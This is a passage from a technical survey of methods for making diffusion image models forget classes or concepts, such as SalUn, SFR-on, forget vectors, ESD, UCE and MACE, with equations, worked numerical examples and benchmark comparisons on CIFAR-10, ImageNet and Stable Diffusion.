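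The penalty should be 0 for moving the weights by $(1,-1)$, because the two changes cancel out, and 4 for moving them by $(1,1)$. The diagonal version gives a penalty of 2 for both. In a network with millions of weights, almost all the information is in the off-diagonal entries, which this version leaves out.

Their alternative penalises movement only along $\mu$ and takes no more computation than the diagonal penalty. They tested both penalties on models that learned new classes in stages, combined with a form of replay in which the new model is trained to match the old one's denoising predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average FID was 61.2 with replay alone, 72.6 with replay and the diagonal penalty, and 50.5 with replay and the new penalty. Adding the diagonal penalty to replay also worsened the average FID on MNIST, a set of clothing images and ImageNet, although on ImageNet it reduced how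 much the earlier classes deteriorated.

The diagonal penalty may still be useful in Selective Amnesia, since Wang and colleagues were adding classes rather than removing one, and Heng and Soh's model improved a great deal when $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 10. But it may help mainly by limiting how far the weights move overall, with little benefit from singling out the important ones. Comparing it with a penalty that is equally strong on every weight would help settle this.

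The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on how the code computes the Fisher information. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several ways of doing this for classifiers. The correct method squares each example's gradient and then averages. Popular software libraries sum the gradients over a batch before squaring. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the correct average is 1, but the shortcut gives 0. On an MNIST task, the shortcut needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than exact computation did. Using Heng and Soh's $\lambda=10$ with a different Fisher calculation may therefore give a very different penalty.

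### Cost and choice of surrogate

Heng and Soh list the computation needed for the Fisher information among the method's limits. The ELBO of a diffusion model is a sum over all noise levels, so a full calculation for 5,000 images and 1,000 levels would take five million passes through the network. Sampling the levels at random takes far fewer passes. Wang and colleagues found that the average gradients at different levels point in similar directions, which suggests that sampling would give a similar result. For classifiers, van de Ven recommends using fewer examples and computing each one's contribution exactly. With only 500 examples, accuracy on a CIFAR-10 task was 84.6%, compared with 84.9% for the full dataset and 69.5% with no penalty.

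The other limit is that someone has to choose the surrogate by hand. Static is easy to generate and works for any class, but it is a poor response to a request for a portrait. In their Stable Diffusion experiments, Heng and Soh used pictures of other people instead. Corollary 1 is little help with this choice because it favours whatever is furthest from the forget class, whether or not the result would be useful or acceptable to the person who asked for the image.

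## How are label-driven diffusion models made to forget a class?

Selective Amnesia makes a label-driven diffusion model forget a class by training it on random noise and replayed images, which took 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10. Later methods are meant to be faster or to need less data. SalUn and SFR-on change only some of the model's weights, variational diffusion unlearning (VDU) needs no images of the retained classes, and forget vectors change none of the weights.

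Simpler approaches do badly. In *SalUn*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried several on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model that was supposed to forget airplanes. Gradient ascent and training on wrong labels ruined the model's images of the other classes, while further training on only the retained classes did not stop it from generating airplanes.

### SalUn

SalUn, short for "saliency unlearning", trains on wrong labels but freezes half of the weights. To decide which half, it computes the gradient of the ordinary denoising loss $\mathcal L_f$ on forget-class images, using the original weights $\theta^*$. A large gradient, positive or negative, means that the weight has a strong effect on how well the model draws the class. The mask is

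$$m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \big|\partial\mathcal L_f/\partial\theta_i\big|\ge\gamma \text{ at } \theta^*,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and Fan and colleagues set the threshold $\gamma$ to the median, so that half of the weights can change. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb E\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c')-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_f)\big\|^2+\beta\,\mathcal L_r(\theta)$$

over the unfrozen weights. Here $x_t$ is a noisy forget-class image, $c_f$ is its true label and $c'$ is a different label. If the forget class is "airplane" and $c'$ is "bird", the model learns to treat a noisy airplane labelled "airplane" as if the label were "bird". The term $\mathcal L_r$ is ordinary training on the retained classes, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It also stops the model from matching the two predictions the other way round, by drawing airplanes when asked for birds.

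In practice, the wrong label for each class seems to be fixed. When Sun and colleagues applied SalUn to five CIFAR-10 classes, nearly all the images generated for each forgotten label showed a single other class. This was always the next class in the dataset's standard order, with the last class, truck, turning into the first, airplane.

SalUn needs images of both the forget class and the retained classes. On CIFAR-10 it took 1,000 steps, which Sun and colleagues timed at 10.6 minutes on one GPU. Half of the weights stay the same, but the developer has to store a complete altered model.

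The choice of weights appears to matter. When Fan and colleagues froze a random half instead, some requests for airplanes produced noise and several other classes got worse. They show this with sample images and give no scores.

However, the mask ignores how much the retained classes depend on a weight. Suppose weight A has a gradient of 2 on the forget class and 2 on the retained classes, while weight B has gradients of 0.5 and 0.1. With a threshold of 1, SalUn changes A and freezes B. Changing B would be safer, because its gradient is five times as large on the forget class as on the retained classes.

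### SFR-on

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, take the retained classes into account throughout. They ask which small step would bring the model's outputs closest to those of the retrained reference model while barely changing its outputs on the retained data. Their approximate answer is

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;H_r^{-1}\,\big[H_f^*\,(H_r^*)^{-1}\big]\,\nabla\mathcal L_f .$$

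$H_r$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss at the current weights. $H_f^*$ and $H_r^*$ are the corresponding matrices for the forget and retain losses at the retrained weights. The formula starts with gradient ascent on the forget loss. The bracket then favours weights that matter more to the forget class than to the others, and $H_r^{-1}$ shrinks changes that the retained classes are sensitive to.

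Nobody knows the retrained weights in advance, and the matrices are too large to compute for a big network. SFR-on therefore approximates the formula in five steps:

1. Compute each weight's squared gradient on the forget data, $F_{f,i}$, and on the retained data, $F_{r,i}$. Select the weights for which $F_{f,i}/F_{r,i}\ge\gamma$. For generators, Huang and colleagues use $\gamma=3$.
2. Give each forget-class image a weight that is larger when the model's loss on it is still low.
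3. Take one gradient ascent step on these images, changing only the selected weights.
4. Take one or more ordinary training steps on the retained classes, changing any weight.
5. Move the model a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its old weights to the new ones, and repeat from step 2.

In the example with weights A and B, the ratios are 1 and 25, so SFR-on selects B and leaves A out of the ascent.

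The image weights in step 2 are

$$\tilde\varepsilon_i=\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)\,N_f\,\frac{\ell_i^{-\lambda}}{\sum_j \ell_j^{-\lambda}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $N_f$ is the number of forget-class images, and $k$ counts the repetitions up to a total of $K$. With $\lambda=0.5$, two images with losses of 0.01 and 0.04 start with weights of 1.33 and 0.67. The ascent therefore concentrates on images the model still handles well, and the first factor makes it fade out by the end.

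Steps 3 and 4 substitute for $H_r^{-1}$. Suppose the retain loss is $\tfrac12(10\,\theta_1^2+0.1\,\theta_2^2)$, both weights start at 0, and the ascent moves both to 0.1. Five repair steps at a learning rate of 0.05 bring $\theta_1$ back to 0.003 but leave $\theta_2$ at 0.098. The repair undoes nearly all of the change to $\theta_1$, which harms the retained classes more, and keeps most of the change to $\theta_2$. It has to stop early because continuing to the minimum would return both weights to 0 and undo the forgetting completely.

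The published settings are simpler than the theory suggests. For both the CIFAR-10 model and the ImageNet model DiT-XL/2, Huang and colleagues used a single repair step and $\alpha=1$. With $\alpha=1$, step 5 adopts the repaired weights, so the method alternates one ascent step with one training step. This is the scheme that collapsed in Mandal and Gottwald's tests, except that SFR-on adds a mask and a fading ascent. On DiT-XL/2, SFR-on also used a much lower learning rate for ascent (0.0000001) than for repair (0.0001). The low ascent rate may explain SFR-on's stability as well as the curvature argument does.

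Like SalUn, SFR-on needs images of both the forget class and the retained classes and produces a complete altered model. It is much quicker than SalUn on CIFAR-10, where it took 50 repetitions and 4.5 minutes.

### Spectral saliency

Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, filter the directions of an update where SalUn filters individual weights. The weights of a network layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient $G$. A singular value decomposition splits it into simple components,

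$$G=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the strength of component $i$. At each step, the method keeps the strongest 70% of the components and discards the rest. It can be added to any method that minimises a forgetting loss plus a retain loss, and for image generators Bai and colleagues add it to SalUn.

They argue that a weak component is often one where the two aims cancel out. Suppose the forgetting loss has the gradient $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1)$ and the retain loss has $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,-0.9)$, so their sum is $\mathrm{diag}(5,\,0.1)$. A descent step of size $\eta$ along the strong component lowers the forgetting loss by $15\eta$ and the retain loss by $10\eta$. The same step along the weak component lowers the forgetting loss by $0.1\eta$ but raises the retain loss by $0.09\eta$. Bai and colleagues prove more generally that if either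 aim has a clear effect along a component and the combined gradient is nearly zero there, the two gradients must point in nearly opposite directions.

The argument explains why discarding weak components is safe, but it doesn't show that doing so helps much. In the example, discarding them avoids a loss of $0.09\eta$ in a step that gains $10\eta$.

The data requirements are the same as SalUn's, and the decomposition adds little time. On the CIFAR-10 model, 100 steps took about 40 seconds, nearly the same as SalUn alone.

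### VDU

SalUn and SFR-on need images of the retained classes, and SalUn also needs labels. VDU needs only images of the forget class, so it works on models without labels. Panda and colleagues designed it for developers who no longer have the rest of the training data. They count Selective Amnesia among the methods that require access to the full dataset, although it uses replay images generated by the model itself.

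The derivation starts from Selective Amnesia's formula for $p(\theta\mid D_r)$, the distribution of the weights given only the retained data. Panda and colleagues look for the bell curve that is closest to this distribution in KL divergence, treating the weights as independent. If weight $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ given all the data, the search reduces to minimising

$$-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{x_0\in D_f}\Big[\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big\|^2\Big]+\gamma\sum_i\frac{(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

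Minimising the first term raises the denoising error on the forget class, and minimising the second keeps the weights near their old values. The setting $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, balances the two.

The first term is gradient ascent, with the errors weighted as in the ELBO, so VDU has the weakness that led Heng and Soh to use a surrogate. Only the penalty stops the ascent, which can continue without limit if $\gamma$ is too small.

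Panda and colleagues tested VDU on unlabelled models of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and tinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On MNIST, longer training removed all the 1s but ruined the other digits. VDU avoids the computation that replay requires, but it has to estimate a mean and variance for every weight. It can change all the weights, so the result is again a complete altered model.

### Forget vectors

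A forget vector changes what goes into the denoiser and leaves the network alone. The denoiser receives a noisy image $x_t$ and an embedding $e(c)$, the list of numbers into which the model converts the label. Sun and colleagues add a learned offset to each:

$$\epsilon_\delta(x_t,t,c)=\epsilon_{\theta^*}\big(x_t+\delta_x,\;t,\;e(c)+\delta_c\big).$$

The offsets are the same at every step and for every label, so the system doesn't need to detect requests for the forget class. Under classifier-free guidance, $\delta_x$ affects both the labelled and the blank-label predictions, while $\delta_c$ affects only the labelled one.

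To learn the offsets, Sun and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb E_{D_f}\big\|\epsilon_\delta(x_t,t,c_f)-\tilde\epsilon\,\big\|^2+\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_{D_r}\big\|\epsilon_\delta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 .$$

The second term keeps the predictions for retained classes close to the original ones. The target $\tilde\epsilon$ in the first term is either the original model's prediction for another class chosen at random or, as in ESD, a prediction that points away from the forget class.

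Surprisingly, an offset added to every label can remove one class while largely preserving the others. The image offset $\delta_x$ alone did not remove the class, as FA stayed at 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on DiT-XL/2. With $\delta_c$ alone, DiT-XL/2 forgot golden retrievers, but accuracy on the retained classes fell by 5.5 points. Using both offsets reduced that drop to 1 point. One possible explanation is that each class's embedding can move some distance before the model stops generating that class, and training finds a direction in which this distance is much shorter for the forget class than for the others.

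The method is sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, using a random other class as the target lowered retained accuracy by 9.5 points, while pointing away from the class lowered it by 0.2. On DiT-XL/2, the random class lowered it by 1 point and pointing away lowered it by 9. Raising $\lambda_1$ from 1 to 10 on DiT-XL/2 prevented forgetting altogether. Sun and colleagues chose their settings using automobiles, cats and golden retrievers, then kept them for the other classes.

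A forget vector has 3,200 numbers for the CIFAR-10 model and 5,248 for DiT-XL/2, which has 675 million weights. Storing one for DiT-XL/2 takes 21 kilobytes, compared with 2.7 gigabytes for an altered model. Training one takes 9.1 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on DiT-XL/2. This is about as long as other methods take, because each step still runs through the whole network. The method needs images of the forget class and the retained classes, but they can be generated. For DiT-XL/2, Sun and colleagues used 500 generated images of the forget class and 2,000 of the retained classes.

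The forget vector suppresses the class only while it is applied. Removing it restores the original model exactly. This is useful to a company that wants to reverse the change, but it means the vector offers no protection once someone else has the weights. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude adversaries who try to counteract the vector. Like a filter, the vector suits a model that people can use only through its provider.

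The training also preserves the model's blank-label predictions, so the model may still generate images of the forget class when no label is given. The same may happen with SalUn, because its loss targets only the response to the forgotten label. FA doesn't measure this.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In the 2026 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues compare four methods on five CIFAR-10 classes and five ImageNet classes. Each cell gives FA as a percentage, then FID on the retained classes.

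| Forget class | Original | Selective Amnesia | SalUn | SFR-on | Forget vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Automobile | 99.8 / 19.4 | 0 / 23.6 | 0.2 / 21.2 | 0 / 20.7 | 0.2 / 19.2 |
| Cat | 99.0 / 18.9 | 14.2 / 21.3 | 1.4 / 20.3 | 7.4 / 18.4 | 0.8 / 18.2 |
| Dog | 99.4 / 18.5 | 8.6 / 21.2 | 0 / 20.2 | 0.2 / 18.9 | 0.2 / 18.2 |
| Horse | 100 / 18.6 | 0 / 21.1 | 0.6 / 20.7 | 0 / 19.9 | 0 / 19.5 |
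| Truck | 100 / 19.2 | 0 / 29.0 | 0.8 / 20.5 | 0 / 20.6 | 0.4 / 18.4 |
| **ImageNet (DiT-XL/2)** | | | | | |
| Cockatoo | 100 / 24.6 | 0 / 348.8 | 91.2 / 18.5 | 0 / 13.6 | 2.0 / 19.1 |
| Golden retriever | 100 / 24.6 | 0 / 299.0 | 46.1 / 25.3 | 0 / 17.8 | 0.2 / 18.3 |
| White wolf | 99.6 / 24.6 | 0 / 45.9 | 0 / 15.2 | 0 / 23.3 | 0.8 / 16.9 |
| Arctic fox | 100 / 24.6 | 0 / 393.9 | 45.9 / 408.1 | 0 / 16.1 | 2.0 / 18.7 |
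| Otter | 100 / 24.6 | 29.8 / 321.2 | 87.5 / 19.7 | 0 / 16.4 | 1.0 / 17.8 |

On CIFAR-10, FA is below 2% in 17 of the 20 tests. The exceptions are cats and dogs under Selective Amnesia and cats under SFR-on. The two Selective Amnesia results may partly reflect how the classifier scores static. The forget vector has the best FID for every class, but its lead over SFR-on for cats is only 0.2.

These figures come from more than one set of experiments. Huang and colleagues, who developed SFR-on, ran Selective Amnesia and SalUn for their 2024 paper. Sun and colleagues appear to have copied the results for all three methods from that paper, since the figures in their table match to the last digit. They did rerun SalUn and SFR-on for their separate tests on nudity.

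Mixing FID scores computed from different sample sizes may slightly favour the forget vector on CIFAR-10, because larger samples tend to lower FID. Huang and colleagues report using 1,000 generated images per retained class, while Sun and colleagues used 5,000.

Bai and colleagues' 2026 comparison also relies on the same older results, and its figures for the three older methods match the 2024 paper exactly. They report that SalUn with spectral filtering reaches an FA of 0–1% on these five CIFAR-10 classes, with FID between 15.2 and 16.3. They give no FID for the unaltered model, which scored between 18.5 and 19.4 in Sun and colleagues' tests. The altered model appears to beat the original by about three points, but the two may have been measured under different conditions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

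Results for classifiers show that a method's score can depend heavily on who runs it. Both teams made an image classifier forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, then averaged its gap from a retrained classifier over four scores, where lower is better. Huang and colleagues found an average of 1.20 for SFR-on and 3.03 for SalUn. Bai and colleagues, whose method builds on SalUn, found 2.04 for SFR-on and 1.21 for SalUn. Each team got the better result for the method it had developed or built on, although differences between their membership tests may account for part of the reversal.

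### Results on ImageNet

On DiT-XL/2, Selective Amnesia has an FA of zero for four of the five classes, but its FID rose from 24.6 to between 46 and 394, so it damaged the rest of the model, severely in four cases. The zero FA doesn't count as success, because a model that can no longer draw anything recognisable will also fail to draw the target class.

SalUn's results varied widely by class. It worked well on white wolves but barely suppressed cockatoos and otters, leaving FA at 91% and 88%. When the forget class was arctic foxes, it ruined the model, yet the classifier still assigned 46% of the requested images to that class.

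SFR-on reached an FA of 0% on all five classes, and the forget vector reached 2% or less. Both had a lower FID than the original model, but SalUn's FID also fell, to 18.5, when it left most of the cockatoos in place, so the lower scores don't show that forgetting improved the images. They may partly reflect the effect of strong guidance on FID, discussed earlier, and differences in measurement, since the original model's score comes from Sun and colleagues and SalUn's from Huang and colleagues.

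### Why CIFAR-10 success didn't carry over

A model with a thousand classes can still be made to forget one. SFR-on and the forget vector both worked on DiT-XL/2, and Mandal and Gottwald replaced golden retrievers with Labradors in the same model without raising its FID.

Model size alone doesn't explain the failures either. Fan and colleagues used SalUn to make Stable Diffusion, whose denoiser has 860 million weights, forget each class of Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. When the forgotten class was requested, a classifier assigned an average of only 0.2% of the generated images to it. Bai and colleagues obtained the same average in their own runs. Both teams checked image quality only on the other Imagenette classes, so they could have missed damage elsewhere in the model.

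Huang and colleagues attribute the two methods' failures to their design. Selective Amnesia computes its Fisher information once, at the original weights, and the estimate becomes less accurate as the weights change. SalUn's mask can select weights that the retained classes also need. Both criticisms are reasonable, and Wang and colleagues add to the first by finding that the diagonal Fisher approximation is poor in diffusion models. But Huang and colleagues tested the parts of their own method on classifiers and the CIFAR-10 generator, which doesn't establish what caused the failures on DiT-XL/2.

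The training settings may offer another explanation, though this is conjecture. Each step on CIFAR-10 used a batch of 128 images, while Huang and colleagues used one image at a time on DiT-XL/2, presumably to fit the model on a single GPU. SalUn's 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 would therefore have covered about 14,000 images per retained class, counting repeats, compared with about ten in its 10,000 steps on DiT-XL/2. Gradients from single images are also much noisier, and the learning rate was the same for both models.

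A shortage of retained images can't be the whole explanation, because SFR-on used even fewer. Its 500 steps covered about one image for every two retained classes. But it took only a twentieth as many noisy steps as SalUn or Selective Amnesia, and its ascent was very gentle.

Huang and colleagues may also have tuned the methods unequally. They gave Selective Amnesia the same penalty strength on both models, $\lambda=10$, and SalUn the same mask size and the same balance between forgetting and retaining. But for SFR-on, they lowered the ascent rate from 0.001 on CIFAR-10 to 0.0000001 on DiT-XL/2, a factor of 10,000. There is little reason to expect $\lambda=10$ to suit both models, since the right value depends on the scale of the Fisher information. SalUn's three outcomes (success, little forgetting and collapse) also suggest unsuitable settings, although the table gives no repeated runs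 to show how much of the variation was chance.

The similarity between some ImageNet classes, which include many breeds of dog and several wolves and foxes, doesn't explain the failures well. SalUn's one clear success was the white wolf, even though the retained classes include a close relative, the timber wolf. Running SalUn and Selective Amnesia again on DiT-XL/2, with larger batches and settings chosen for that model, would show how much the methods themselves contribute to the failures.

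## What changes when the class is described in words?

In a label-driven model, each class has its own input, so an engineer knows which input to target. Text-to-image models have no single input for each class. A user can get a picture of a dog by asking for a dog, a puppy or a playful companion with a wagging tail, and can get nudity by naming an artist who painted nudes. Nobody can list every prompt that leads to a concept, so an unlearning method has to generalise from the few it uses.

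A concept's meaning also spreads through the prompt. Stable Diffusion's text encoder gives each word an embedding $e_i$ that depends on other words in the prompt. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices turn this embedding into a key $k_i=W_ke_i$ and a value $v_i=W_ve_i$. Each region of the image supplies a query $q$, and the layer returns (leaving out a scaling constant)

$$\sum_i a_iv_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j)}.$$

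The keys determine which words affect a region, and the values determine what those words contribute. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker. Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy, because the marker's embedding had absorbed enough of the word's meaning. A method that changes only the response to the word itself can therefore miss part of the concept.

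### Negative guidance: SLD and ESD

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each image away from an unwanted concept while the model generates it. The weights stay the same, so anyone who has them can leave out the steering. ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, trains the steering into the weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from the distribution they want the altered model to have:

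$$p_\theta(x)\propto\frac{p_{\theta^*}(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(c_f\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

Here $p_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the original model's distribution, $p_{\theta^*}(c_f\mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two images, one with a 90% probability of showing the concept and one with 10%. With $\eta=1$ the second image becomes nine times as likely as the first, and with $\eta=3$ it becomes 729 times as likely.

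Taking the gradient of the logarithm, applying Bayes' rule and rewriting the result as noise predictions gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c_f)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big].$$

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a negative scale, $s=-\eta$. At each training step, the new model generates a partly denoised image from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image with and without the name, and training moves the new model's prediction for the name toward the target. ESD needs only the name and trains for 1,000 steps, with one image per step.

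Guidance at generation time strengthens the effect. If the blank-prompt prediction hasn't changed, sampling with $s=7.5$ and $\eta=1$ gives the blank prediction minus 7.5 times the bracket. The altered model then moves away from the concept as strongly as the original moved toward it.

Gandikota and colleagues use two versions of ESD. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it mostly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u trains the other layers, which contribute to a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. They recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

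For styles, 13 volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that an image came from a given artist. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). ESD-x reduced this average to 1.12, and SLD reduced it to 2.00. Objects were harder to erase. Across the ten Imagenette classes, ESD-u lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of the erased class from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54.2% of images after that class was erased, though the churches often lacked crosses.

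Erasing a word with ESD doesn't reliably erase its synonyms. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, used ESD to erase "nudity" and compared the model's noise predictions before and after. The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed substantially, but those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed little. On a set of ordinary prompts that had all produced nude images before, the altered model still produced them for 20%. Using an automatically optimised target, meant to represent the whole group of related words, reduced this to 6%.

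### Solving for new weights: UCE

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new key and value matrices directly, in less than a minute. They choose a set $E$ of concepts to edit, each with a substitute $c_i^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to preserve. With $W_0$ for an original matrix, the new one minimises

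$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2 .$$

The first sum makes the layer respond to "Van Gogh", for example, as it used to respond to "art". The second keeps its other responses the same. Because this is a least-squares problem, it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W_0c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

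Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the layer outputs one number, using the weights $W_0=(5,1)$. UCE should map "Van Gogh" to the original output for "art" and preserve the outputs for "art" and "Monet". The solution is $W=(2.28,1.96)$.

| Word | Embedding | Old output | Desired output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | (1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 2.28 |
| art | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.96 |
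| Monet | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.00 |

Two weights can't satisfy three conflicting aims, so UCE satisfies each one only approximately. If "Monet" weren't on the list, the weights $(1,1)$ would satisfy the other two aims exactly but lower Monet's output to 1.4.

Stable Diffusion 1.4's text embeddings have 768 numbers, which leaves much more room, but that room is still limited. Using a list of 1,000 artists, Gandikota and colleagues erased up to all 1,000 while preserving the rest. After 100 erasures FID was 15.1, close to the original 14.5, but after 500 it was 72.4. They suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to generate images well. Conflicting aims, as in the example, may also contribute to the decline.

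On Imagenette, UCE left the erased class in 2.6% of images and had 79.8% accuracy on the other classes, both better than ESD-u. It did worse on nudity, reducing it by 49% compared with 64% for ESD-u. The earlier ESD paper reported an 83% reduction on the same prompts, from 796 images to 134, so the two papers presumably counted nudity differently.

*Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE by repeating the edit in rounds and producing a sparse matrix, one in which many weights are zero.

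### Adapters for many concepts: MACE

MACE combines a closed-form edit with training, and can erase up to 100 concepts. It works in three stages:

1. It edits the key and value matrices so that the words around the target no longer carry its meaning. In "a photo of an airplane", for example, the surrounding words get the keys they would have if the prompt mentioned the sky instead. The keys of "airplane" itself stay the same at this stage.
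2. It trains a small adapter, known as a LoRA, for each concept. The adapter adds a matrix $BD$ to the weights, where $B$ and $D$ are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than the original. The method generates eight images of the concept, marks where the object appears in each, and trains the adapter to reduce the attention that those regions pay to the concept's name.
3. It solves another least-squares problem to find one set of weights that reproduces every adapter's response to its own concept. A simple weighted sum would make the adapters interfere with one another.

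The second stage concentrates on later denoising steps, when little noise remains. Lu and colleagues explain that a portrait of Paul Walker starts as a vague outline that could become anyone, so changing the early steps could affect other people named Paul. Changing the later steps mainly affects the details that make him recognisable. They found that concentrating on later steps helps most when the erased names overlap with others.

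*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that training a separate adapter for each concept takes a lot of compute. MACE also relies on denoising steps, so it doesn't work on autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece.

### Suppressing internal features: SAeUron

SAeUron, by Cywiński and Deja, changes the denoiser's internal activations during image generation rather than its weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. If an activation were 3 units of a "cat" feature plus 1 unit of a "grass" feature, suppressing the cat feature would leave the grass feature.

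The right features can be hard to find because the autoencoder learns them without being told which concepts matter, so one concept may be spread over several features. *SAEmnesia* (2025) identifies this as a weakness because it makes erasing a concept more work. It uses labelled concepts in training to link each concept more closely to its own feature.

*SAeUron* (2025) reports the best results of its time on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of objects and painting styles. Generation takes about 10% longer with this method. It can suppress some concepts that were missing from the autoencoder's training data, but less accurately. Like a forget vector, it offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

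### Strength and relevance: Brad Pitt

Selective Amnesia needs more computation than these methods, but it lets the developer choose what the model generates instead. To make Stable Diffusion 1.4 forget Brad Pitt, Heng and Soh used 1,000 generated images of middle-aged men as the surrogate and 5,000 images from varied prompts for replay. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs, although they say they could get similar results in six hours on two. They did the same for Angelina Jolie with images of middle-aged women, then generated 1,000 test images for each celebrity.

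| Method | Brad Pitt: detector score | Brad Pitt: no face | Angelina Jolie: detector score | Angelina Jolie: no face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.606 | 10% | 0.738 | 12% |
| SLD | 0.005 | 14% | 0.033 | 12% |
| ESD-x | 0.020 | 35% | 0.034 | 33% |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.075 | 6% | 0.077 | 4% |

All three methods sharply reduced the detector score (the average probability that a detected face is the celebrity's), and Selective Amnesia reduced it least. But about a third of ESD's images had no face, even though every prompt asked for a person. Heng and Soh found that some of these images had nothing to do with the prompt. *All but One* (2023) also reports that ESD tends to replace erased concepts with unrelated ones.

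The training targets help explain the difference. ESD trains the model to move away from a concept without specifying a replacement. The direction toward "Brad Pitt" presumably includes features shared by most men, such as a face, so moving away from it can remove those too. Selective Amnesia trains the model on a specific replacement, which keeps the image relevant. That replacement shares many features with Brad Pitt, so a few of the new faces may still resemble him.

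Increasing ESD's strength, $\eta$, removes more nudity but also affects unrelated images. With $\eta=1$, ESD-u removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered accuracy on Imagenette objects by 7%. With $\eta=3$, the figures were 88% and 14%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 removed only 4 points more of the nudity cases, for a total of 92%, but lowered accuracy by 34%.

### Local and global concepts

Heng and Soh call a person a *local* concept, because prompts for a person usually include the name. They call nudity a *global* concept, because many prompts can produce it without mentioning it. To erase nudity, they trained the layers outside cross-attention, as in ESD-u. They used the prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual", with pictures of clothed people as the surrogate.

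They tested the result on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images but often contain no explicit words. They also generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The table gives the total number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected, including armpits, bellies and feet.

| Model | I2P prompts | "A photo of a naked person" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 809 | 3,845 |
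| SLD | 204 | 1,363 |
| ESD-u | 133 | 254 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 768 |

Selective Amnesia reduced detections by 80% on the explicit prompt but by only 64% on I2P. SLD did better on I2P, with a 75% reduction compared with 65% on the explicit prompt. Heng and Soh found that the I2P prompts that still produced nudity generally mentioned artists or figures associated with it, whose names weren't in the four training prompts. ESD-u did best on both tests, although it again tended to produce images unrelated to the prompt.

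A model can also draw a local concept that the prompt doesn't name. Angelina Jolie played Maleficent on film, and the original model drew Jolie when asked for a realistic portrayal of the character. After Selective Amnesia had erased "Angelina Jolie", the model drew a different woman in the role, so the erasure also affected a prompt that didn't include her name.

Forgetting can also spread to people the model should still draw, which Heng and Soh call *concept leakage*. Erasing Jolie slightly changed the model's pictures of Jennifer Aniston but had little effect on those of Oprah Winfrey or Jackie Chan. Heng and Soh suggest that the model associates Jolie more closely with Aniston because both are women of similar ethnicity. Training only the cross-attention layers left the pictures of Aniston unchanged, but forgetting then carried over less well to prompts that didn't name Jolie. This evidence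 comes from a handful of sample images.

### Descriptions and close neighbours

Newer benchmarks measure both kinds of spread. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tests how erasure affects related concepts, but its indirect prompts are short synonyms, such as "physical combat" for "fight". *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) uses full descriptions that never name the concept. It covers 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles, company logos and unsafe content.

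The table shows results for 79 kinds of object in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two columns give the share of images that still show the erased object. The last two give the share that correctly show a different object that was requested.

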